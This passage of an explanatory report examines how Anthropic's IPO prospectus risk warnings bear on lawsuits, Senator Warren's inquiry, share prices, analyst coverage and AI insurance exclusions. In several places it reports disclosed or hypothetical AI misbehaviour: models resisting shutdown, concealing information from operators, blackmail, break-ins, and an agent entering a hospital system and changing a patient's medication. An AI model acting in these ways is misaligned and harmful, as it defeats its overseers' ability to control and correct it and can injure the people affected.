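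If OpenAI goes public, its prospectus could help or hurt it in such cases. A state could use a frank warning about harm to young users to support its claim that the company knew of the problem, while a reassuring statement would give the state something else to challenge.

### Warren's letter to Anthropic

Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 27 October. She cited the company's disclosure that its own advanced models could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Common Dreams' *Ahead of Anthropic IPO, Warren Warns*. That description goes further than the filing, in which Anthropic warned about advanced AI in general, and only if it lacked appropriate safeguards.

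Warren also objected that Americans would end up owning the shares through retirement accounts invested in index funds, which buy every company in a stock index. Index providers had dropped their waiting periods for newly listed companies, according to Infobae's *Warren advierte que la salida a bolsa de Anthropic obligará a fondos* (2026). This is a serious problem for a system based on disclosure, because a warning helps investors who can decide not to buy, but an index fund has to buy the shares whatever warnings the prospectus contains.

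Warren asked ten questions and set a deadline of 3 November. On 18 November, the day before trading began, she said Anthropic had failed to answer for the threat to retirement savings and the financial system. She called on the SEC to protect investors, according to Common Dreams' *Ahead of Anthropic IPO, Critics Warn of Potential Threat*. One senator can't force a company to reply, but a congressional committee can issue subpoenas. Democrats won back control of Congress in November, so Warren may soon be able to seek answers through a committee.

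### The lawsuit to stop new models

On 12 November, four non-profits asked a California court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new AI models. The non-profits are the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. They sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets courts order companies to stop unlawful or unfair practices. They also allege that the companies are creating a public nuisance, meaning a harm to the community as a whole.

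The complaint states that "Defendants know these systems do not consistently act in accordance with their intentions", according to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*. It also alleges that the companies know of no reliable way to control their systems. Press accounts of the complaint mention incidents and executives' public remarks as support, but not the wording of any prospectus. Anthropic's risk factors would still be useful evidence for these allegations.

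#### Why knowledge matters

In 2017, a California appeals court upheld a finding that three companies had created a public nuisance by promoting lead paint for use inside homes. The local governments that sued had to use decades-old records to prove that the companies knew of the danger when they promoted the paint. A lawyer suing Anthropic can start with a document that the company wrote for the public and its directors signed.

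A company's own statements can normally be used as evidence against it, despite the hearsay rule, which excludes many out-of-court statements. A plaintiff could therefore quote Anthropic's admissions that its safeguards are incomplete and that, as IBTimes UK reported, people inside the company had raised concerns about existential risk. The company would then struggle to argue that nobody there had thought of these dangers.

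The warning "Our models could resist shutdown" shows that Anthropic had considered the possibility, but not that it expected this to happen or that it was careless. Since companies list many remote risks, a judge may give a general warning little weight. Statements about what has already happened are stronger evidence of knowledge. A warning filed in October also does not prove what the company knew in April. The earlier drafts could help establish that, since each one shows what Anthropic was prepared to write at the time.

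Executives' remarks are often weaker evidence. The complaint cites Sam Altman's 2015 comment that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world". He made it seven years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so we can learn little from it about what the company knows about its current models.

#### The companies' answer

Meta declined to comment on the lawsuit, and the other four companies did not immediately respond. Defendants in California normally have 30 days after receiving a complaint to respond in court, so the companies' formal answers were not due before mid-December.

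The companies are likely to challenge the groups' right to sue. California's Unfair Competition Law requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property because of the practice they are suing over. The groups say they had to divert resources to deal with the harms of AI, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. The state's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so this objection may not end the case.

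The companies have a better argument about the remedy, a ban on new models. Matthew Platkin, the groups' lawyer, said it is "patently illegal" to release products that a company knows are "unsafe in any respect", according to Orlando Advocate's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI*. That is too broad, because car makers may sell cars even though they know that cars will kill people every year. To justify a ban, the groups would probably have to show that the danger is serious and likely enough to outweigh the benefits. The companies can also argue that legislators, rather than a San Francisco judge, should decide whether a whole industry may continue its research.

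The groups have much more material from some of the five defendants than from others. If the case depends on what each company knew, Anthropic's candour could put it in a worse position than a competitor that wrote less. That competitor would still be at risk, since the groups can also use system cards and incident reports, and can ask the court to order the companies to hand over internal test results.

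## How investors, analysts and insurers read the warnings

Investors reportedly ordered about six times as many Anthropic shares as the company was offering, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. Meanwhile, insurers have been excluding AI from ordinary business policies. These reactions are compatible because an insurer has far more reason than a shareholder to worry about a rare disaster. A shareholder who paid $83 for a share can lose at most $83, and could gain several times that if Claude succeeds. An insurer collects a fixed premium and may have to pay out hundreds of times as much after an accident.

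### The share price since the offering

Anthropic set a price range of $70 to $78, then sold about 980 million shares at $83, according to The Tech Portal. The shares first traded at $111.50, 34% above the sale price (Hindustan Times), and fell to just over $97 by the end of the day (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). The later prices in the table come from a German market report, *Anthropic Aktie* (2026).

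| Date in 2026 | Event | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 10 November | Price range | $70–78 |
| 18 November | Offer price | $83 |
| 19 November | First trade | $111.50 |
| 19 November | First close | Just over $97 |
| 25 November | Lowest price up to 4 December | $73.85 |
| 27 November | Close | $91.88 |
| 30 November | Close | $106.45 |
| 4 December | Close | $126.00 |

Within a week of the first trade, the shares had fallen to 11% below the offer price. By 4 December they were 52% above it, and the company was worth about $1.66 trillion.

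A first-day gain of 17% is ordinary. Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida who keeps the standard statistics on US share offerings, puts the average since 1980 at roughly 19%. Anthropic and its selling shareholders could still have raised about $13.7 billion more by selling at the closing price. The first day's trading gives no sign that the warnings frightened buyers away, but it doesn't show that buyers ignored them.

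### Why these prices can't isolate the warnings

Economists usually measure how news affects a company's share price with an event study. They compare the price just before and just after the news, and subtract the rest of the market's movement over the same period. The method works best when the news is a surprise and nothing else happens to the company on the same day.

The effect of Anthropic's warnings can't be measured by a fall in its share price, because the company had no listed shares when the warnings were reported. Business Today's *‘Resist shutdown, conceal info’* relayed the passages on shutdown, concealment and blackmail from the Reuters report in late September, seven weeks before Anthropic set the offer price. Buyers in November could have read the warnings before they placed an order, so the $83 offer price already reflected any effect.

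Anthropic's expected valuation fell during those weeks. According to The Tech Portal, people were discussing $2 trillion in early October, and the offer price implied about $1.5 trillion, counting employees' options and similar rights. The risk factors may not be the cause, because investors also learned in that period that Anthropic's growth had slowed. thezvi reports that prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes such as the company's value, implied a drop of about 4% on the third-quarter revenue figure alone. Prediction-market prices from the days around the Reuters report would be the closest thing to a test of whether the warnings affected the valuation.

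Since the listing, other news has obscured any effect of the warnings. Stan notes that major US share indexes fell to seven-month lows on Anthropic's first day of trading. AI shares then dropped sharply while Jensen Huang was briefly out as Nvidia's chief executive, and his return helped start a rally, according to finanzen.at's *Is Anthropic Stock a Buy at $121?* (2026). On 4 December, a report that OpenAI had missed its revenue targets pulled down most AI shares but lifted Anthropic's to a record high.

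Even safety news reached investors alongside other news. On 30 November, Amodei postponed the training of the next large model by six weeks for safety reasons, and the shares rose 15.9%. *Anthropic Aktie* describes investors as seeing the delay as a sign of strength. But investors were also reacting that day to an analyst's forecast of strong growth and to the company's inclusion in the MSCI world indexes, which obliges index funds to buy the shares. MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Shares Gap Up* classed the forecast and the index inclusion as positive and the delay as neutral.

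### What a warning should do to a share price

If investors see a 3% chance of an incident that would halve Anthropic's value, the company's expected value falls by 1.5% (3% × 50%). At the offer price, this comes to about $1.25 a share, or $22.5 billion for a company worth $1.5 trillion. On the first day of trading, the price fell by about 13% between the opening trade and the close, and nobody could find a 1.5% effect in a price that moves so much for other reasons.

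The warning itself would probably change the price by even less, because its effect depends on how much it changes investors' minds. An investor who raised their estimate of the chance from 2% to 3% after reading the prospectus would pay only about 0.5% less, or some 40 cents a share.

The discount could also be larger than in the simple calculation. If a serious AI incident brought down Nvidia, Microsoft and the rest of the stock market together with Anthropic, shareholders would lose money just when their other investments were doing badly. They normally want extra compensation for such a risk, so they pay less for the share. Investors can reduce their exposure to an incident confined to one company by spreading their money over many companies.

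#### An outcome that destroys everything

A risk that would make all assets worthless gives an investor no reason to prefer one share to another. Two shares that would be worth $100 and $50 without the risk are worth $90 and $45 if its probability is 10%, so the first still costs twice as much as the second. Moving into safer assets doesn't help either. Comparing Anthropic's shares with its bonds, thezvi writes that if AI kills everyone, "the stock and the bond perform identically".

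Companies' relative prices would move a little because they earn their profits at different times. With a 1% yearly chance of extinction, a dollar of profit expected next year is worth 99 cents before any other discount, and a dollar expected in 20 years is worth 82 cents. A fast-growing company with most of its profits far in the future would therefore lose more than a mature one. Analysts call the value of those distant profits the terminal value. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026), a list of joke risk factors published before the real ones, jokes that the company decided to keep the word "terminal" out of investors' heads.

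Anthropic's share price may be high because investors think extinction is unlikely, but that is not the only possible explanation. An investor who believed Evan Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance of extinction within a decade could still sensibly buy the shares, because they would pay off in every future where money was useful.

#### Interest rates

The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argued in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates* (2023) that such beliefs should still show up in financial markets by raising real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. People have less reason to save if they expect to die before they can spend the money, or if they expect AI to make everyone so much richer that an extra dollar will mean less to them. Borrowers would then have to offer more interest to attract savings.

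A textbook equation shows the sizes involved:

*r ≈ ρ + δ + γg*

Here *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* is people's impatience, *δ* is the yearly chance of extinction, *g* is the growth of consumption, and *γ* measures how quickly extra money loses its appeal as people get richer. Suppose *ρ* is 1%, *γ* is 1 and *g* is 1.5%. Without any extinction risk, the real rate is 2.5%. A 10% chance of extinction over ten years is roughly 1% a year, which would raise the rate to about 3.5%. If people instead expected 5% growth and no catastrophe, the rate would be 6%.

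Chow and his co-authors found that countries with higher expected growth tend to have higher long-term real interest rates. Since those rates were low when they wrote, they concluded that markets did not expect either outcome soon.

One objection is that traders can't collect on a bet against humanity's survival. Someone who sells bonds because they expect the risk of extinction to raise interest rates makes money only if other traders come to agree before the extinction happens. The three economists answer that people who expect a catastrophe can still benefit by borrowing money and spending it now. Few people who fear AI seem to have taken out large loans. They may not fully believe their own estimates, or they may dislike debt.

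Interest rates are the right place to look for a belief in extinction, but they would be a poor measure of the effect of a few sentences in one prospectus. Real rates also move by a percentage point because of government deficits, inflation or central banks. People who fear that AI will take their jobs may save more, which lowers rates. And a rise in rates would not show whether people expected a boom or a disaster.

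### Research on whether risk factors inform investors

Large samples avoid some of these problems, because unrelated news tends to average out over thousands of filings. John Campbell and colleagues, in *The information content of mandatory risk factor disclosures in corporate filings* (2014), studied annual reports from the first years after the 2005 rule took effect. They counted words about different kinds of risk, such as lawsuits, taxes and debt. Companies that faced more risk wrote more about it, and wrote most about the kinds they were most exposed to. When a company disclosed more risk than its circumstances predicted, its share price tended to fall around the filing date and to be more volatile afterwards.

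This is good evidence that risk factors were informative in those years. They may have become less so as companies copied each other and the sections grew longer. Anne Beatty, Lin Cheng and Haiwen Zhang found in *Are Risk Factor Disclosures Still Relevant?* (2019) that markets reacted to unexpected risk disclosures before the 2008 financial crisis but much less after it.

In *The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures* (2016), Ole-Kristian Hope, Danqi Hu and Hai Lu measured how specific companies' risk-factor sections were. They used a computer program to count names of people, places and organisations, sums of money, percentages, dates and times, then divided the total by the length of the section. When sections were more specific, share prices and trading volumes reacted more strongly and analysts were better at judging the company's risk. Anthropic's sentence about existential risks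 would score zero on this measure. Its account of the four break-ins, which includes the length of the sessions, would score higher.

In *Lazy Prices* (2020), Lauren Cohen, Christopher Malloy and Quoc Nguyen compared US companies' filings from 1995 to 2014 with each company's previous filing. Most companies copy most of their text from year to year, so a change may have a reason. The researchers simulated a portfolio that bought shares in companies whose wording had hardly changed and bet against companies that had changed theirs a lot. Changes to the risk factors produced the highest returns, up to 1.88% a month (over 22% a year) above what standard models predicted. Share prices barely moved when the companies filed, but bad news followed months later, which investors could apparently have anticipated by comparing the two filings.

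The result is an average, and such trading strategies often become less profitable once researchers publish them. It still counts against the argument that investors had absorbed Anthropic's warnings just because they were public. Professional investors probably read the year's largest prospectus more closely than a typical annual report, though 93 pages of risk factors would be hard for anyone to read attentively.

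For companies selling shares for the first time, the closest study is *The Information Content of IPO Prospectuses* (2010) by Kathleen Hanley and Gerard Hoberg. They separated each prospectus's original wording from wording it shared with recent offerings or with others from the same industry. Companies with more original content set more accurate offer prices, and their shares rose less on the first day. More standard content had the opposite effect. Hanley and Hoberg argue that original text comes from work done before the offering, so the banks depend less on investors' orders to discover what the company is worth. In their account, the amount of risk text matters less than whether that work uncovered new information.

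Research on AI disclosures has mostly counted them so far. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025), by Lucas Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, examined more than 30,000 annual reports from over 7,000 US-listed companies. The share that mentioned AI risk rose from 4% in 2020 to 43% in 2024, but many passages were generic or gave little detail about what the company was doing to reduce the risk. The study didn't measure share prices. If the earlier findings also apply to AI disclosures, investors will have learned little from most of these passages.

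### What analysts wrote about safety

Analysts who cover Anthropic have mainly written about revenue and computing power. Of the 13 whose ratings MarketBeat had collected by 30 November, 12 recommended buying the shares and one recommended holding them, with an average target price of about $156. The targets it lists range from $135 at Wolfe Research to $300 at Arete Research, while Morningstar estimated a fair value of $92. Because the highest figure is more than three times the lowest, an outsider could not tell whether analysts had taken a few per cent off for safety risks.

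In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an interview from before the public filing, the interviewer asked the analyst Rolfes what risk rogue models present for investors. Rolfes accepted that the problem was real, but his questions about computing capacity were much more concrete. He wanted the prospectus to show how much capacity Anthropic had already contracted for 2027 and 2028, how much was under construction, and what late delivery would cost. An analyst can put those numbers into a spreadsheet, but nobody has a comparable number for the chance that a model resists shutdown at a large customer.

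PitchBook (2026) gave Anthropic's governance a score of 8.0 before the filing and expected the prospectus to move it to between 5.5 and 8.5, the widest range in its scorecard. It wanted to know whether the founders would control the votes and whether the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects four of the seven directors, would keep its position. These are partly safety questions because the answers determine who could decide to hold back a profitable but dangerous model. David Hsu of the Wharton School told CBS News that Anthropic's warning described "a governance issue with potentially societal consequences" rather than an ordinary technology risk.

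MarketBeat's note on the six-week training delay is a rare example of a safety decision described in commercial terms. MarketBeat wrote that the delay might postpone a new product, but that the added safeguards could support customers' trust. To an analyst, most AI safety measures similarly have a cost with a known date and a benefit whose timing is hard to predict.

### Competing readings of Anthropic's text

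The most sceptical view is that Anthropic listed these risks for legal protection, as every company does before it sells shares. Ritter told CBS News that companies planning to go public commonly disclose a wide range of risks, and they have an incentive to do so under the liability rules. Critics of this view point to the unusual content and to SpaceX's much shorter risk section. But Anthropic had already published so much about its models' misbehaviour that a lawyer's caution can explain the unusual content too. Routine protection therefore accounts for more of the text than it might seem, including some of the most specific passages.

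Protection against lawsuits doesn't explain everything Anthropic has told its investors. On the day of the listing, Amodei said in a statement that the most difficult safety work was still ahead. He promised that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe and would remain under human control, and that it would "not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times. A cautious lawyer would have preferred a vaguer statement, because shareholders can quote a broken promise in court. People who think the company is being candid can also point to the training delay less than two weeks later.

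Neither action did the company or its founders much harm, however. The founders hold 50.1% of the votes, so dissatisfied shareholders can't remove them, and the share price rose on the day of the delay. A voluntary disclosure that visibly hurt the company would be better evidence of candour.

Others suspect that the warnings are advertising. Critics have long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing", or promoting its products as dangerously good, according to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026). The founders' letter in the prospectus partly supports this charge. The founders wrote that "to build AI is to harness cognition itself" and that anything so powerful can do harm as well as good, according to Boston 25 News. Anthropic also told investors that it expects the market to "reward" reliable and secure AI systems, Business Today reports.

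Anthropic's share price offers some evidence that alarming news can help the company. At the end of November, Anthropic published research showing that AI was making progress on the mathematics behind modern encryption, which protects bank transfers and private messages. The US National Security Agency then urged a faster move to new encryption methods. *Anthropic Aktie* reports that investors saw the company as a symbol of how capable AI had become, and the shares rose 8.3% in a day.

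That episode concerned a capability. The ability to break codes makes a model very valuable to someone, but a tendency to hide information from its operator makes it less valuable. The theory of doom marketing explains Anthropic's warnings about weapons and cyberattacks reasonably well, but it explains the warnings about resistance to shutdown badly, because a company that wanted only to impress customers would have left those out.

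Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes as thezvi, makes the opposite complaint, that Anthropic understated the danger. The best evidence for this is the contrast between the filing's brief mention of extinction and the probabilities that Amodei and Hubinger have given elsewhere. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic played down how much it would be willing to sacrifice for safety. On his reading, it would not slow down on its own and would wait for the rest of the industry.

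Anthropic could answer that a prospectus is the wrong place for personal estimates that range from near zero to 25%. The November delay also counts slightly against thezvi's prediction, since Anthropic announced it without waiting for its competitors. But the delay was only six weeks, and one might expect a company that saw a serious chance of catastrophe to give up more.

Lawyers appear to have chosen what to include in the text, and the company's safety research gave them much more material than usual. This explains why the text can be unusually informative about break-ins, which the company had records of, and still strike a reader like thezvi as evasive about extinction, on which the company had only opinions.

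### The warning about insurance

Anthropic told investors that after a catastrophic AI incident, "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may have enough capacity or expertise to cover the harm. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* quotes this passage and Anthropic's admission that it may be unable to get cover for some AI liabilities "on commercially reasonable terms, or at all". Some headlines said the risks are bigger than the insurance industry, but Anthropic wrote only that they might be.

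Capacity is the amount insurers can promise to pay without risking their own collapse, and it depends on whether losses are independent. An insurer might cover 1,000 businesses that each have a 1% chance per year of losing $10 million because of an AI agent. If the losses are independent, it can expect about ten claims a year and will rarely see more than 20, so $200 million is nearly always enough. If all 1,000 businesses use the same model and a flaw affects either all of them or none, the average loss is still $100 million a year, but the insurer has a 1% chance each year of owing $10 billion.

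A widely used AI model could cause many losses at once, whereas house fires usually happen separately. National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight* compares an employee's bad email, which reaches one customer, with a chatbot's bad answer, which may reach thousands.

Uninsured losses fall on shareholders, and Anthropic has already had some. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that the company's insurance didn't cover all of the $1.5 billion it agreed to pay to settle a copyright lawsuit. Anthropic also disclosed that it has promised to bear certain losses for other parties, with no upper limit, and that insurance for its directors and officers is becoming more expensive. OpenAI had about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, about a fifth of Anthropic's settlement, according to a Financial Times report summarised in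 The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*.

Both companies can afford losses on this scale. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. But Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, almost all of it on computing, so the cash isn't only for covering accidents.

Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO warning on AI catastrophe risk is “a signal”* that the head of cyber insurance at Liberty called Anthropic's warning "a signal". In July, three months before the prospectus became public, Jergler (2026) reported in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* that insurers were already preparing to exclude AI risks.

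### What insurers now exclude

Until recently, most insurance policies didn't mention AI. A policy that covered injuries to third parties covered them whether a person's or a program's mistake caused them. Lawyers call this "silent AI" coverage, after the "silent cyber" coverage that existed until insurers began to exclude computer attacks and sell separate policies for them.

In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard forms for American insurers, published three exclusions for general liability policies, the basic cover that most businesses carry against claims by outsiders. National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* describes them and some individual insurers' versions:

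| Form or insurer | What it excludes |
|---|---|
| ISO form CG 40 47 | Injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (such as defamation) arising from generative AI |
| ISO form CG 40 48 | Only the personal and advertising injury |
| ISO form CG 35 08 | Injury and damage from products or completed work, if generative AI caused it |
| Berkley | Any claim arising from anyone's use, deployment or development of AI |
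| Philadelphia | Content made for a third party with generative AI as part of a service |
| Hamilton Select | Professional liability claims that in any way involve the customer's use of generative AI |

Berkley's version would leave an AI developer with almost no cover, because nearly all of its work is developing AI. The other forms matter more to the developer's customers.

By mid-2026, insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law. That count includes every form insurers want to have available, whether or not any policy contains it, and Bloomberg Law describes the rollout as limited. But National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* predicts that similar wording will spread to other types of insurance, including directors and officers policies.

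Exclusions can leave a gap between two policies. Suppose a software company's agent enters a hospital's computer system without permission and changes a patient's medication, and the patient dies. The company's general liability policy would normally cover a death, but not with form CG 40 47 attached. Its cyber policy would cover the intrusion, but such policies usually exclude bodily injury, as Digi24's *Avertismentul Anthropic* notes in its summary of a CNBC report. The company could then have to pay the patient's family itself, unless a third policy applied.

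New policies written for AI can fill the gap, with conditions. Bloomberg Law found that some cover only a listed model used for its declared purpose, which would be little help if an agent did something nobody had planned. Others exclude "black-box" systems whose behaviour the customer can't explain. Customers may struggle to explain a model's behaviour when, as Anthropic admits in its prospectus, even developers "cannot fully control any given output or behavior".

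People in the industry disagree about whether AI needs its own insurance. John Doyle, the chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). His colleague Jaymin Kim told CNBC that AI is only a new way of causing familiar kinds of damage. Vikram Desai of the consultancy Accenture compared the situation with the early years of cyber insurance, when insurers moved the risk into separate products. Doyle's concern about confusion is reasonable, though brokers have an interest in broad policies that are easy to sell. A definition of AI wide enough to include predictive text would be hard to apply, and American courts usually interpret unclear wording against the insurer.

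Insurers can exclude a risk without expecting a disaster. They exclude wars, for example, mainly because they can't estimate the losses or spread them. Zurich North America told CNBC that AI is hard to assess because it changes quickly and companies don't always know where their employees are using it.

Insurance has the same limit as share prices when it comes to the worst outcomes. Bloomberg Law observes that insurance would become largely irrelevant if AI did civilisation-scale harm. Most AI accidents would be far smaller, and specialists told CNBC that insurers may impose their own standards for those before governments pass comprehensive laws. An insurer could refuse to cover an agent unless the customer kept a full log of the agent's actions and could cut off its access immediately. Customers would then have a financial reason to check for themselves whether an agent stops when they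 tell it to.
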